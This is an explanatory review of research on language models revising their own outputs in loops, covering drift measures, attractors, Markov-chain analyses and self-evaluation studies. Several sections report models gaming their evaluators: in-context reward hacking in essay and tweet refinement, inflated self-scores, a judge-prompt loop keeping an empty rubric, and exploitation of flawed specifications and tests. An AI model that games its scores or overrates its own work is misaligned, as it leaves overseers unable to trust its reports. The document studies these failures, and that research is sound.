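# What happens when a language model repeatedly pushes its own output further

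## What a self-referential loop is and how its drift is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large amount of text and generates new text in response to an input. A person usually writes that input, but in a self-referential loop, the model's own output becomes part of its next input at each step. This happens when someone asks a chatbot to polish the same draft several times, or when a software agent keeps revising its own plan. Researchers study these loops to learn which features of the text keep growing with repetition, which level off, and which fade.

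A writer might give a model a paragraph in favour of a new bicycle lane with the request "make it more persuasive", then return each result with the same request until the model has revised it five times. In an invented example, one sentence starts as "A lane on Mill Road may reduce accidents" and ends as "Every day without a lane on Mill Road puts lives at risk." The later sentence is longer, more emotional and no longer says "may", but only readers could settle whether it is more persuasive. Length, certainty and emotional tone are properties of the text, and they don't necessarily change together.

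A round is one pass through the loop, from the last output to the next. Drift is a change in some property that keeps the same direction over many rounds. Amplification is drift that strengthens something the text or the model already had. An attractor is a value or pattern that loops move towards from many different starting points.

### The parts of a loop

The generator is the model and its sampling settings. Most models pick each next word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. The instruction is the request, here "make it more persuasive". The evaluator is the model, program or person that scores an output and so guides the next round. The update rule determines what goes into the next round's input.

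Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, writes the process as two alternating steps:

Y(t) ~ P( · | X(t); f )

X(t+1) = N( X(t), Y(t) )

X(t) is the text that goes into the model in round t, f is the instruction, and Y(t) is the output, drawn at random from the model's probability distribution P. The update rule N combines the old input and the new output into the next input. The notation has no term for an evaluator, and the bicycle-lane loop has no separate evaluator either, since its author passes every version to the next round, whatever it looks like.

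A judge only measures a loop's output, whereas an evaluator's assessments also affect what the loop produces next. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, and afterwards had a Gemini model compare some of the versions. Gemini was a judge, because its scores never went back into the loop. In other loops, the model that revises the text also evaluates it. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, wrote an evaluation, and then either adopted the draft or declared the work finished, all without any outside judgement.

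### Replace, append and dialogue

Under the replace rule the new output overwrites the old one, as when someone pastes each version into a fresh chat window:

- Round 2 input: instruction + version 1
- Round 3 input: instruction + version 2

Under the append rule the record only grows:

- Round 2 input: instruction + original paragraph + version 1
- Round 3 input: instruction + original paragraph + version 1 + version 2

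The dialogue rule also keeps the record, but with a label on each piece to show who produced it:

- Round 2 input: original paragraph and first request (user), version 1 (model), second request (user)
- Round 3 input: all of the above, version 2 (model), third request (user)

The choice of rule affects whether the lost "may" can be recovered. If round 1 drops it, a replace loop keeps no trace of it, and a later round could restore it only by chance. Under the other two rules, the original wording remains available to later rounds, at least for a while. Models accept a limited amount of text, and many systems cut the record well before that limit. Kaplanski's main experiments kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so an append loop eventually lost its earliest rounds as well.

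Max Woolf's *write better code* (2025) is an everyday example of the dialogue rule. Woolf took the idea from users of image generators, who had been asking for the same picture with more and more of some quality, and tried it on a small programming exercise about a list of a million random integers. Claude wrote a solution, Woolf replied "write better code", and the exchange repeated. According to Willison's (2025) summary, the model began to apply real speed optimisations, but some rounds introduced new bugs and the code often became more verbose.

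Many working systems combine these rules. Stroganov's loop replaced the system prompt at each step but added a handover note in which the model described what it had changed and why.

### Loops that retrain the model

None of these loops change the model, so a new chat starts from the same model as before. Other loops train models on model outputs, so any drift ends up in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and remains after the session ends.

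Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, built loops of this kind deliberately. They first gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), by finetuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. That model generated new examples, the researchers trained the next model on them, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification only if a model from the fourth cycle or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait. They set this margin to avoid mistaking noise in the scoring for a trend.

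When a model is retrained on its own output, the designer chooses where each cycle starts. It can start from the original model, so that only the generated examples carry over, or from the previous cycle's model, so that the effects of earlier training can accumulate. This choice is loosely similar to the one between replacing and appending, since both determine how much of the past carries into the next step.

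### Measuring drift

To measure movement in meaning, researchers turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings by direction: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. If V(t) is the embedding of the output of round t, the standard measures are:

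drift from origin = 1 − cos( V(1), V(t) )

change between rounds = 1 − cos( V(t−1), V(t) )

growth factor = size of output t ÷ size of output 1

where cos(U, V) is U·V divided by the product of the two lengths. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used these definitions in a twelve-round prompting study, with size as the word count for prose and the number of lines for code.

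A loop can score low on one of the first two measures and high on the other. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and each round turns the arrow 10 degrees in the same direction. The change between rounds is 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015, so the loop seems to have nearly stopped. But after nine rounds the arrow is at a right angle to its starting position, and drift from origin is 1. In a loop that flips back and forth between two very different versions, the change between rounds stays large while drift from origin keeps returning to zero.

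The formula also starts from the model's first output, so it misses the changes the model made to the human text in round 1, which can be most of the total change. Wu and colleagues measured each revision by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions between consecutive versions and dividing by the length of the longer one. With sampling randomness at its minimum, the average was 0.059 for the first revision and 0.0003 for the tenth. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) avoids the problem by comparing each version with the starting text.

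Tacheny also warns that raw cosine similarities are high even between texts with little in common, because embedding models place their outputs within a narrow cone of directions. The paper corrects for this with a curve fitted to human similarity ratings. Such a curve preserves the order of distances, so it is fairly safe to conclude that one loop drifted further than another under the same embedding model, but much less safe to interpret a raw distance of, say, 0.2 on its own.

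Some properties, such as how much certainty a text expresses, need their own measure. Changing "may" to "is" barely affects a sentence's topic and might barely move its embedding, but it changes what a reader comes away believing. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of two texts expressed more certainty, and presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first position. They compared its judgments with those of 129 people. The people agreed with one another only weakly, and the model tracked their average better than the typical individual did, which makes its judgments a usable but imprecise measure.

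A single run proves little, because random sampling alone can change where a loop finishes. Kaplanski ran pairs of identical append loops and found that about 35% of the pairs finished in different groups of similar texts, a rate called the stochastic floor. If an experimenter changes something and 50% of runs finish in a different group, the effect of the change is much smaller than 50%, because many of those runs would have differed anyway.

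### What "without limit" means

A rising line over five rounds is compatible with almost any future. To say what growth without limit would be, it helps to have a model of the loop that tracks one property, x, from round to round:

x(t+1) = a + s·x(t)

Let x be the number of superlatives per sentence. Then a is the number that each round adds regardless of what is already there, and s is the share of the existing ones that carries over. If x ever stops moving, it does so at a value L for which L = a + s·L, which gives L = a/(1−s). Subtracting L from both sides of the recurrence gives

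x(t+1) − L = s·( x(t) − L )

so every round multiplies the distance from L by s. When the absolute value of s is below 1, the distance shrinks towards nothing and x settles at L from any starting point, hopping from one side of L to the other on the way if s is negative. When s is exactly 1 there is no such L, and x rises by a in every round as long as a is positive. When s is above 1 the distance itself grows, and x typically accelerates away.

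Suppose that a = 0.3 and s = 0.4. These numbers, like everything in the table, are invented.

| Round | s = 0.4, start 0.9 | s = 0.4, start 0.1 | s = 1, start 0.9 | s = 1.2, start 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.436 | 1.5 | 1.956 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 1.8 | 2.647 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 2.1 | 3.477 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 2.4 | 4.472 |

Both columns with s = 0.4 approach 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5 superlatives per sentence. At that level, each round removes 60% of them, or 0.3 per sentence, and adds 0.3 back. With s = 1 nothing is lost, so each round adds another 0.3 and the total grows without limit. In the second column, the property grows almost fivefold and then levels off, so evidence of amplification is not evidence against settling, or vice versa.

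Unbounded drift is drift that shows no sign of levelling off before an outside limit, such as the maximum output length, stops it. The definition refers to signs because a loop can only be observed for a limited number of rounds. With s = 0.95 and the same start of 0.9, x reaches 2.05 after five rounds, close to the 2.4 of the s = 1 column, although it will eventually settle at 6. Tacheny ran loops for 50 rounds and still does not claim that they had reached a permanent state. Only open-ended properties, such as length, can show unbounded drift. A toxicity score that runs from 0 to 1 has to flatten out somewhere, and a flat line near the top may only mean that the score has little room left to rise.

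One of Stroganov's runs comes close to the definition. Runs were usually capped at 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand to 101, and the model was still elaborating its prompt when the run ended. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only one of its nine runs, whereas the two Claude models did so in every run. The core values stated in the prompts, including honesty, remained stable throughout, so a loop that never stops may still leave a particular property unchanged.

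Real loops sometimes follow the recurrence closely. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate attractors. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) fits the change in a drift measure D as a + b·D, which is the same equation with s = 1 + b and a settling value of −a/b. In Wu and colleagues' runs at the default sampling setting, edits shrank along a curve that works out to each round's edit being about 0.40 times the last, down to a small residue that never quite vanished. The recurrence is still a simplification, because it assumes that a and s stay constant and that the next value depends only on the current one. The second assumption is doubtful for append and dialogue loops, where the whole record is part of the input.

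### Three views

One view is that repetition amplifies a model's flaws. In tests by Belem and colleagues, for example, a Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five. A second view is that repeated outputs settle within limits, as the work of Perez, Wu and Dongre and their colleagues suggests. A third is that neither pattern is universal and the result depends on the feedback, meaning what the model is instructed to do and whether the evaluator uses information from outside the model. The three views disagree about which properties, if any, have an s of 1 or more, and about whether the model, the instruction or the memory determines where a loop ends. They also disagree about whether better scores mean better text and whether drift persists once the outputs become training data.

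## The view that repetition amplifies a model's flaws

A loop with an evaluator tends to keep whatever the evaluator rewards. If the evaluator overvalues something, such as length or solemn vocabulary, each round can add more of it, and the text can get worse while its score goes up. The danger seems greatest when the same model writes and evaluates the text. A separate evaluator might catch the generator's mistakes, but a single model that wrongly rates long sentences as thoughtful will tend to write them and then score them highly.

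This can happen without anyone intending it, because a revision can raise the score either by improving the output or by happening to suit the evaluator's errors.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model revises an essay over four rounds. It fixes the easiest problems first, so its improvements raise the essay's real quality by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 points. In each round it also adds some padding, which lowers the real quality by 0.2 points but raises the judged score by 0.3.

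| Round | Real improvement | Judged gain | Real gain | Judged total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The judged score rises by a smaller amount each round, as it would if the model were running out of problems to fix. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the essay stopped improving after round 2 and got worse in round 4. If the real improvements keep halving, the essay is slightly worse than the original after eight rounds, even though its judged score has risen by about 4 points.

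The gap between the two totals grows by 0.5 each round. In the recurrence x(t+1) = a + s·x(t), the gap has a = 0.5 and s = 1, so it grows until the judged score reaches the top of its scale. This assumes that the padding never slows down. If the model pads less once the text is long, or the evaluator begins to penalise padding, the gap can level off.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an extreme case from a working system. One model rated software repositories from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The first model then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every repository. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop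 kept the empty rubric as its best version. The error came from the software rather than from a taste the two models shared, so the argument applies to scoring errors from any source.

### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared the scores a model gave essays in a revision loop with those of human readers. They had the model revise each of 23 personal essays from college applications five times. In every round, one instance acted as the judge, scoring the essay and suggesting changes, and another acted as the author and rewrote it. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other. The judge and author used the same human-written rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. The judge scored each of these from 1 to 10 and also gave an overall score.

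The researchers also varied how much history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings. With 23 essays per setting, each model produced 92 trajectories, each consisting of an original essay and five revisions.

For the human scores, the researchers recruited 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three annotators scored each essay using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same trajectory. The researchers also added an "offline" judge. It was identical to the "online" judge inside the loop, except that it saw one essay at a time without any history, and its scores did not affect later revisions.

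With GPT-3.5, the online judge's scores for the original essays were similar to the human scores. Once the revisions began, the online judge's scores rose far above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores remained close to the human ones. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both the human and online judge scores kept rising. On the rest, the human scores stopped rising after one round or dropped towards the end.

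In one published trajectory, the original essay is about leading a school choral speaking team, and the wind is "howling so loudly" that the writer can barely hear passing cars. Two rounds later, the wind "howled relentlessly" and the rain has become "torrential". The original ends on a joke, an offhand mention that the team made the top three, but the revised version adds two sentences on trust, motivation and collaboration after it. Over the two rounds, the judge raised its score for depth from 6 to 9. The author then returned the same essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the change in these scores is noise.

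The amount of history made a large difference with GPT-3.5:

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between online judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | not statistically significant |

GPT-4 showed less of the problem. Its online scores were still higher than its human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose again towards the end.

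The offline judge's results complicate the idea that the generator and evaluator share a flaw. It was the same model with the same rubric, so if GPT-3.5 simply had a fixed bias toward its own prose, the offline judge should have overrated the revisions too. Scores were inflated only when the judge's input included the history. The results for mismatched histories are less certain, because each setting contained only 23 essays and a real gap could have failed to reach significance.

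### Why shared context matters

Pan and colleagues suggest that the roles of author and judge gradually blur. The two start with different instructions, but as the shared record grows, those instructions make up a smaller part of what each of them reads. Two copies of one model with nearly the same input are then likely to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. The length of the record cannot be the whole explanation, because the clear gap appeared when both roles saw one round, even though there was more history in total in the mismatched settings, where one role saw three rounds and the other saw one.

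Another possibility is that the judge rewards revisions for following its advice. If its feedback called for deeper reflection and the next version adds a paragraph of reflection, the judge may raise the score because the advice was followed, whereas a new reader sees only the paragraph. That would explain why the offline judge's scores stayed closer to the humans' scores, but not the results in the mismatched settings, where the judge could also see earlier rounds.

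More recent models are still sensitive to where a text appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5, rate the same work in different positions. The models tended to rate it more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The effect was strongest when the model had produced the work itself, and in a coding test it raised the ratings of faulty code more than those of working code. Telling a model that it was the author made little difference, and letting it reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

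These experiments suggest that an evaluator in a long dialogue loop will often be too generous from the start, which is one reason to keep author and judge in separate conversations. The experiments involved single ratings, so they don't show that the bias grows from round to round.

### Self-bias in translation and mathematics

Shared history is not the only route to inflated scores. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found growing overestimates in loops where the model saw only the latest output and feedback. They tested six models, among them GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and the much smaller LLaMA2-7B, and defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrates its own work:

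bias = (1/n) · Σ ( model's score for output i − true quality of output i )

An average can hide a lopsided pattern of errors, so they added a second measure, distance skewness. If x(i) is the error in the model's score for output i, and the sums run over all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself, then

distance skewness = 1 − Σ |x(i) − x(j)| ÷ Σ |x(i) + x(j)|

Distance skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when every score is too high (or too low) by the same amount. For example, errors of +6, −2, −2 and −2 have a bias of 0 but a distance skewness of 0.33.

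In the main experiment, the models translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, then refined the translations for ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the errors in its translation and subtracted 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one from a perfect score of 0, down to a minimum of −25. It then wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only if the model scored it higher. Human ratings for every version would have been expensive, so the researchers mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human reference translation.

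GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations better and better scores over the ten rounds, but the BLEURT scores did not improve. All six models overrated their work, GPT-3.5 and the three open models more so than GPT-4 and Gemini. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from the start and end of the loop for each of three models:

| Model | Bias, start | Bias, after ten rounds | Distance skewness, start | Distance skewness, after ten rounds |
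|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations. GPT-3.5's bias grew the least, but it started close to the maximum of 25.

One sentence in the test was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, with healthy rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Over two revisions, "At this point" became "Presently" and "added" became "elaborated", but the rats still developed diabetes. GPT-4 now rated the translation perfect, while the human score was still −11.

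The researchers also tried 100 problems from a standard mathematics test, where quality is easier to establish. A solution scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The model judged its solutions on the same scale, so the bias was the share of solutions it accepted minus the share that were correct. Bias and distance skewness both increased over the rounds, which shows that the problem also occurs when quality isn't a matter of taste.

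Some loops improved the work but also inflated its score, as in the worked example. GPT-3.5 was asked to fit about 30 given words into a text. The share of its texts that included all the words rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, but the model's own estimate of its success rose much faster.

Part of this inflation may come from the loop's selection rule rather than from favouritism. The loop kept a new version only if its score went up, which favours versions that were scored too high by chance, even when the evaluator is impartial. Suppose two translations are equally good, and the evaluator's score for each is off by +1 or −1 at random. If the loop keeps the one with the higher score, that score is too high by 0.5 on average, because it is too low only when both scores are, which happens one time in four. With more versions to choose from, the average error approaches +1.

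Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models pick their favourite from a set of their own translations. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 with a single candidate and 20.9 when it chose from 32. Such inflation can't exceed the evaluator's largest error. Rescoring the selected version would remove the part due to chance, but it won't help if the evaluator consistently misunderstands the task.

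*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about measures of self-bias. When an evaluator is unsure which answer is right, its mistakes can look like a preference for its own answers. Controlling for the evaluator's quality reduced the measured self-preference on a mathematics benchmark by almost 99% on average. On a broad multiple-choice test, however, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

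### Harms that the score leaves out

A loop can also do damage when its evaluator is accurate. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues had models repeatedly refine tweets to increase engagement. The tweets also became more toxic in tests with simulated people, according to the summary by Jane Pan and colleagues.

This failure differs from the one in the essay experiment, where the judge and humans used the same rubric but reached different conclusions. A better judge might have prevented that failure. But if hostile posts really do attract more attention, hostile tweets will score higher on any accurate measure of engagement, so improving the measure would not make the tweets kinder. Whether the hostility counts as in-context reward hacking depends on whether the quality people wanted included civility.

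Making posts more engaging does not always make disinformation more common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the reactions of simulated readers, which is a different process from refining a post within one session. Both models' posts became more engaging. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for Qwen3-8B but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

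### Whether stronger models escape the problem

The main objection to the amplification view is that these are flaws of weak models. Early studies give this objection some support. GPT-4's essay scores were closer to the human scores than GPT-3.5's were. In Xu and colleagues' translation loops, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones. All of these models are now several generations old, so whether the objection holds depends on how newer models behave.

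Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested seven current models. In each run, one model carried out a complete data analysis and wrote a short paper about it, a grader scored the project against 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice. Every model also graded the first and final versions from all the runs, so Alexander could compare the score a model gave its own final projects with the average from the other six graders:

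| Model | Own score minus the other graders' average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were the two best writers, and both scored their own work lower than the other graders did. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because the two models were also the strictest graders of everyone else's projects, and the table doesn't separate any bias about their own work from general strictness.

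A severe evaluator can still be inaccurate. In a separate comparison on 56 student projects, GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points out of 100 below those of human teaching assistants, and Opus 5.5's averaged 41 points below. Haiku 4.5, which was generous to itself, averaged only 6 points below on the 50 projects it marked. Alexander also planted errors in a finished project. Opus 5.5 gave it 82% both before and after the errors made its headline result false, and GPT-6 Sol lowered its score only from 92% to 87%. If a strong evaluator misses an error like this, its feedback gives the writer no reason to fix it.

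A model's bias toward its own work can be large without growing. Haiku 4.5 scored its own first drafts about 50 points higher than the other graders did, but the gap had shrunk to 37 points after the last round. In most of these runs, another model supplied the feedback, and each grader assessed a submission without any shared history, so the experiment doesn't recreate the conditions under which GPT-3.5's essay scores diverged most. The scores were also noisy, and about half of the changes in the third round were no larger than the differences between a grader's repeated scores for the same project.

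In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a longer loop with a single model. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 computational linguistics papers, edited them in response to its own reviews, and repeated this ten times. When the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. Rescoring unedited papers raised 27% of the scores and lowered 28%, so the loop raised scores only slightly.

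Scores rose less when the instructions let the editor invent evidence. That counts against the idea that a model editing in a loop will reliably find whatever its evaluator overvalues, although the researchers suspect that the model's safety training kept it from fabricating much. No humans reviewed the edited papers, so nobody knows whether the higher scores reflected better writing.

Newer models still exploit faulty goals and feedback. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws in their instructions in 50–70% of their initial attempts at writing and coding tasks. *COBALT* (2026) reports considerable in-context reward hacking in the latest models when incorrect tests guide their coding. Both studies show that models still have flaws that repetition could amplify, but neither shows those flaws building up over many rounds. None of these newer studies has human readers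 score every round of a loop alongside its judge, so none directly retests GPT-4's better result in the essay experiment.

The clearest evidence that capability alone does not protect a model comes from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026). Models guessed the star rating that went with a film review, then reconsidered their answer. All five models in the main experiment got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest error at first but declined the most, with its mean squared error rising by 29%. Human annotators who revised their own guesses reduced theirs by 18%. The researchers report the same pattern in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Reconsidering made little difference to the models' results on multiple-choice mathematics questions.

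This was a single revision with no score to optimize, so the decline needs another explanation. Tao and colleagues suggest that the second guesses moved towards the ratings a model gives by default. If so, more revisions would not necessarily keep making the answers worse, because the answers could stop changing once they reached the model's usual rating.

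## The view that repeated outputs settle within limits

On the settling view, whole texts, not just ratings, drift towards a model's usual output and then stop changing much. A model tends to make the same kinds of changes each time it rewrites. After enough rounds, the text already has the features those changes would produce, so the next rewrite changes little.

A text's length and tone may hold steady while its wording changes every round, so an experiment's conclusion about settling can depend on whether it tracks the text itself or some measurement of it.

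### The telephone game

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a row and compare the last version with the first. Perez and colleagues tested language models in a similar way, using a replace loop. They gave a model a human-written text with an instruction, passed its output to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 rounds.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, on 20 starting texts with three instructions. They ran every combination with five random seeds, which makes 1,800 chains. The model had to reword the text while keeping its meaning ("rephrase"), write a new text based on it ("take inspiration"), or carry on from where it stopped ("continue"). Programs scored each output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The starting texts varied widely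 on all four properties, so similar starting texts couldn't explain any similarity in where the chains ended up.

For each model, instruction and property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 rounds from the value at the start:

final = I + s · initial

This is the recurrence from the first section, with 50 rounds counted as a single step. The attractor's position is the value at which that recurrence settles, and its strength is the share of the starting differences that 50 rounds remove:

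position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Suppose that after 50 rounds a text of 400 characters grows to 700, and one of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,100. The starting lengths differ by 1,600 and the final ones by 400, so the slope s is 400/1,600 = 0.25 and the intercept I is 700 − 0.25 × 400 = 600. The attractor has a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and is at 600/0.75 = 800 characters. Another 50 rounds should bring the two texts to 775 and 875 characters.

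All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. "Continue" produced the strongest attraction and "rephrase" the weakest, probably because a request to preserve the meaning keeps each output close to its input, while a freer request gives the model's own tendencies more influence. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its scores quickly gathered near zero. The results were similar with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions.

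Training seems to shape where the chains end. Compared with their versions from before instruction training, two models had a stronger pull on toxicity, and their attractors lay at shorter and more difficult texts. The end points also varied between models, with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 shortening texts on average and GPT-4o-mini lengthening them.

The first round can therefore be a poor predictor of how a chain ends. With "take inspiration", Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model after one round, but after nine rounds the Llama texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

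A weakness of the fitted line is that a low s shows only that the starting value no longer matters. If the first round makes every text 500 characters long and each later round adds 20, all the texts have 1,480 characters after 50 rounds. The formula then gives a perfect attractor at 1,480, although the texts are still growing.

Perez and colleagues ran a check that would catch a case like this, estimating the attractors from the first ten rounds alone and comparing them with the actual values after 50. In the imagined case, the early estimate would be 680 characters, far too low. In the real data, the early estimates matched the later values well, although the researchers judged this by eye. The line can also obscure a split between groups of texts. With both Llama 3 models, positivity ended up in two separate peaks, so a single attractor may describe few of their texts.

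### Repeated rewriting as a Markov chain

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) modelled repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each possible sentence is a state, and a matrix P lists the probability that one sentence turns into another in one round. If the row vector X holds the probability of each sentence now, XP gives the probabilities one round later, and XPⁿ gives those after n rounds.

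The model suits replace loops. In append and dialogue loops, including conversations between copies of a language model, the state would have to be the whole record, which can't return to an earlier state as long as it keeps growing.

The researchers took the first sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles and had four models rephrase each one 50 times. In some runs they used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next word. The same sentence then nearly always produces the same rewrite, so once a sentence comes up for a second time, the loop is stuck. Most of these runs soon reached a sentence that no longer changed or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started from "We begin with a prologue" and went straight into a cycle of two sentences:

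- Round 1: We start with a prologue.
- Round 2: We begin with a prologue.
- Round 3: We start with a prologue.
- Round 4: We begin with a prologue.

Random sampling delays such repetition, sometimes for a long time. In runs of 500 rounds with sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences per chain, depending on the type of source. Between 66% and 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

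These chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, and the researchers estimate that the chains would spend 62% to 74% of their time there in the long run. That estimate is rough because the chains had not reached a stable pattern even after 500 rounds.

Sampling can also let a sentence grow. Llama 3.1 8B received the same opening about a prologue and an instruction to preserve all of its meaning. The sentence grew from 5 words to 24 after ten rounds, 35 after 40 and 36 after 50. By then, it described the prologue as "laying a solid foundation" for later events. The growth had slowed by the end, but one sentence over 50 rounds can't show whether it had stopped.

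### Why loops need not share an end point

A mathematical result seems to favour the settling view. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution X is from another, Y:

D(X ‖ Y) = Σ X(i) · log( X(i) / Y(i) )

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Suppose two loops use the same model, instruction and settings but start from different distributions over sentences. After one more round,

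D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

The inequality means that another round can't make the two loops easier to tell apart. If two different sentences can both turn into the same sentence, the loops lose some of the evidence about where each began, and no later round can restore it. Geng and colleagues prove the inequality for any Markov chain, so it holds for language models but also for a loop that copies its input perfectly. There, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the starting texts stay different forever.

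The two prologue sentences show why the word "equal" matters. Suppose one loop has a 90% chance of being at "begin" and a 10% chance of being at "start", while another has a 50% chance of each. The divergence between them is 0.37. If every round swaps the sentences, the first loop's chances alternate between 10% and 90%, and the divergence stays at 0.37. If each round instead swaps them with a probability of 80%, the divergence falls to 0.12 after one round and 0.04 after two.

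All loops approach the same distribution only if the chain has exactly one set of sentences that it can enter and never leave, and does not move through that set in a fixed rhythm. Rewriting need not satisfy either condition. Two starting sentences can lead to two separate cycles, and the prologue cycle has a fixed rhythm. Sampling makes a shared end point more likely, but common settings exclude the least likely words, so even a random loop may be unable to get from one group of sentences to another. Evidence that loops settle therefore has to come from experiments.

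### Two-step cycles

Cycles like the one about the prologue are common in paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. Its versions in rounds 7 and 9 began "In this way" and called the filibuster a "safeguard", while its version in round 8 began "In this manner" and called it a "protection".

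The researchers measured this pattern with a periodicity score:

τ = 1 − average of d( T(i), T(i−2) )

Here T(i) is the text of round i, and d is the edit distance between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and the larger Llama 3, whose cycle was weaker, scored 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove a cycle. The better evidence is that texts two rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring ones.

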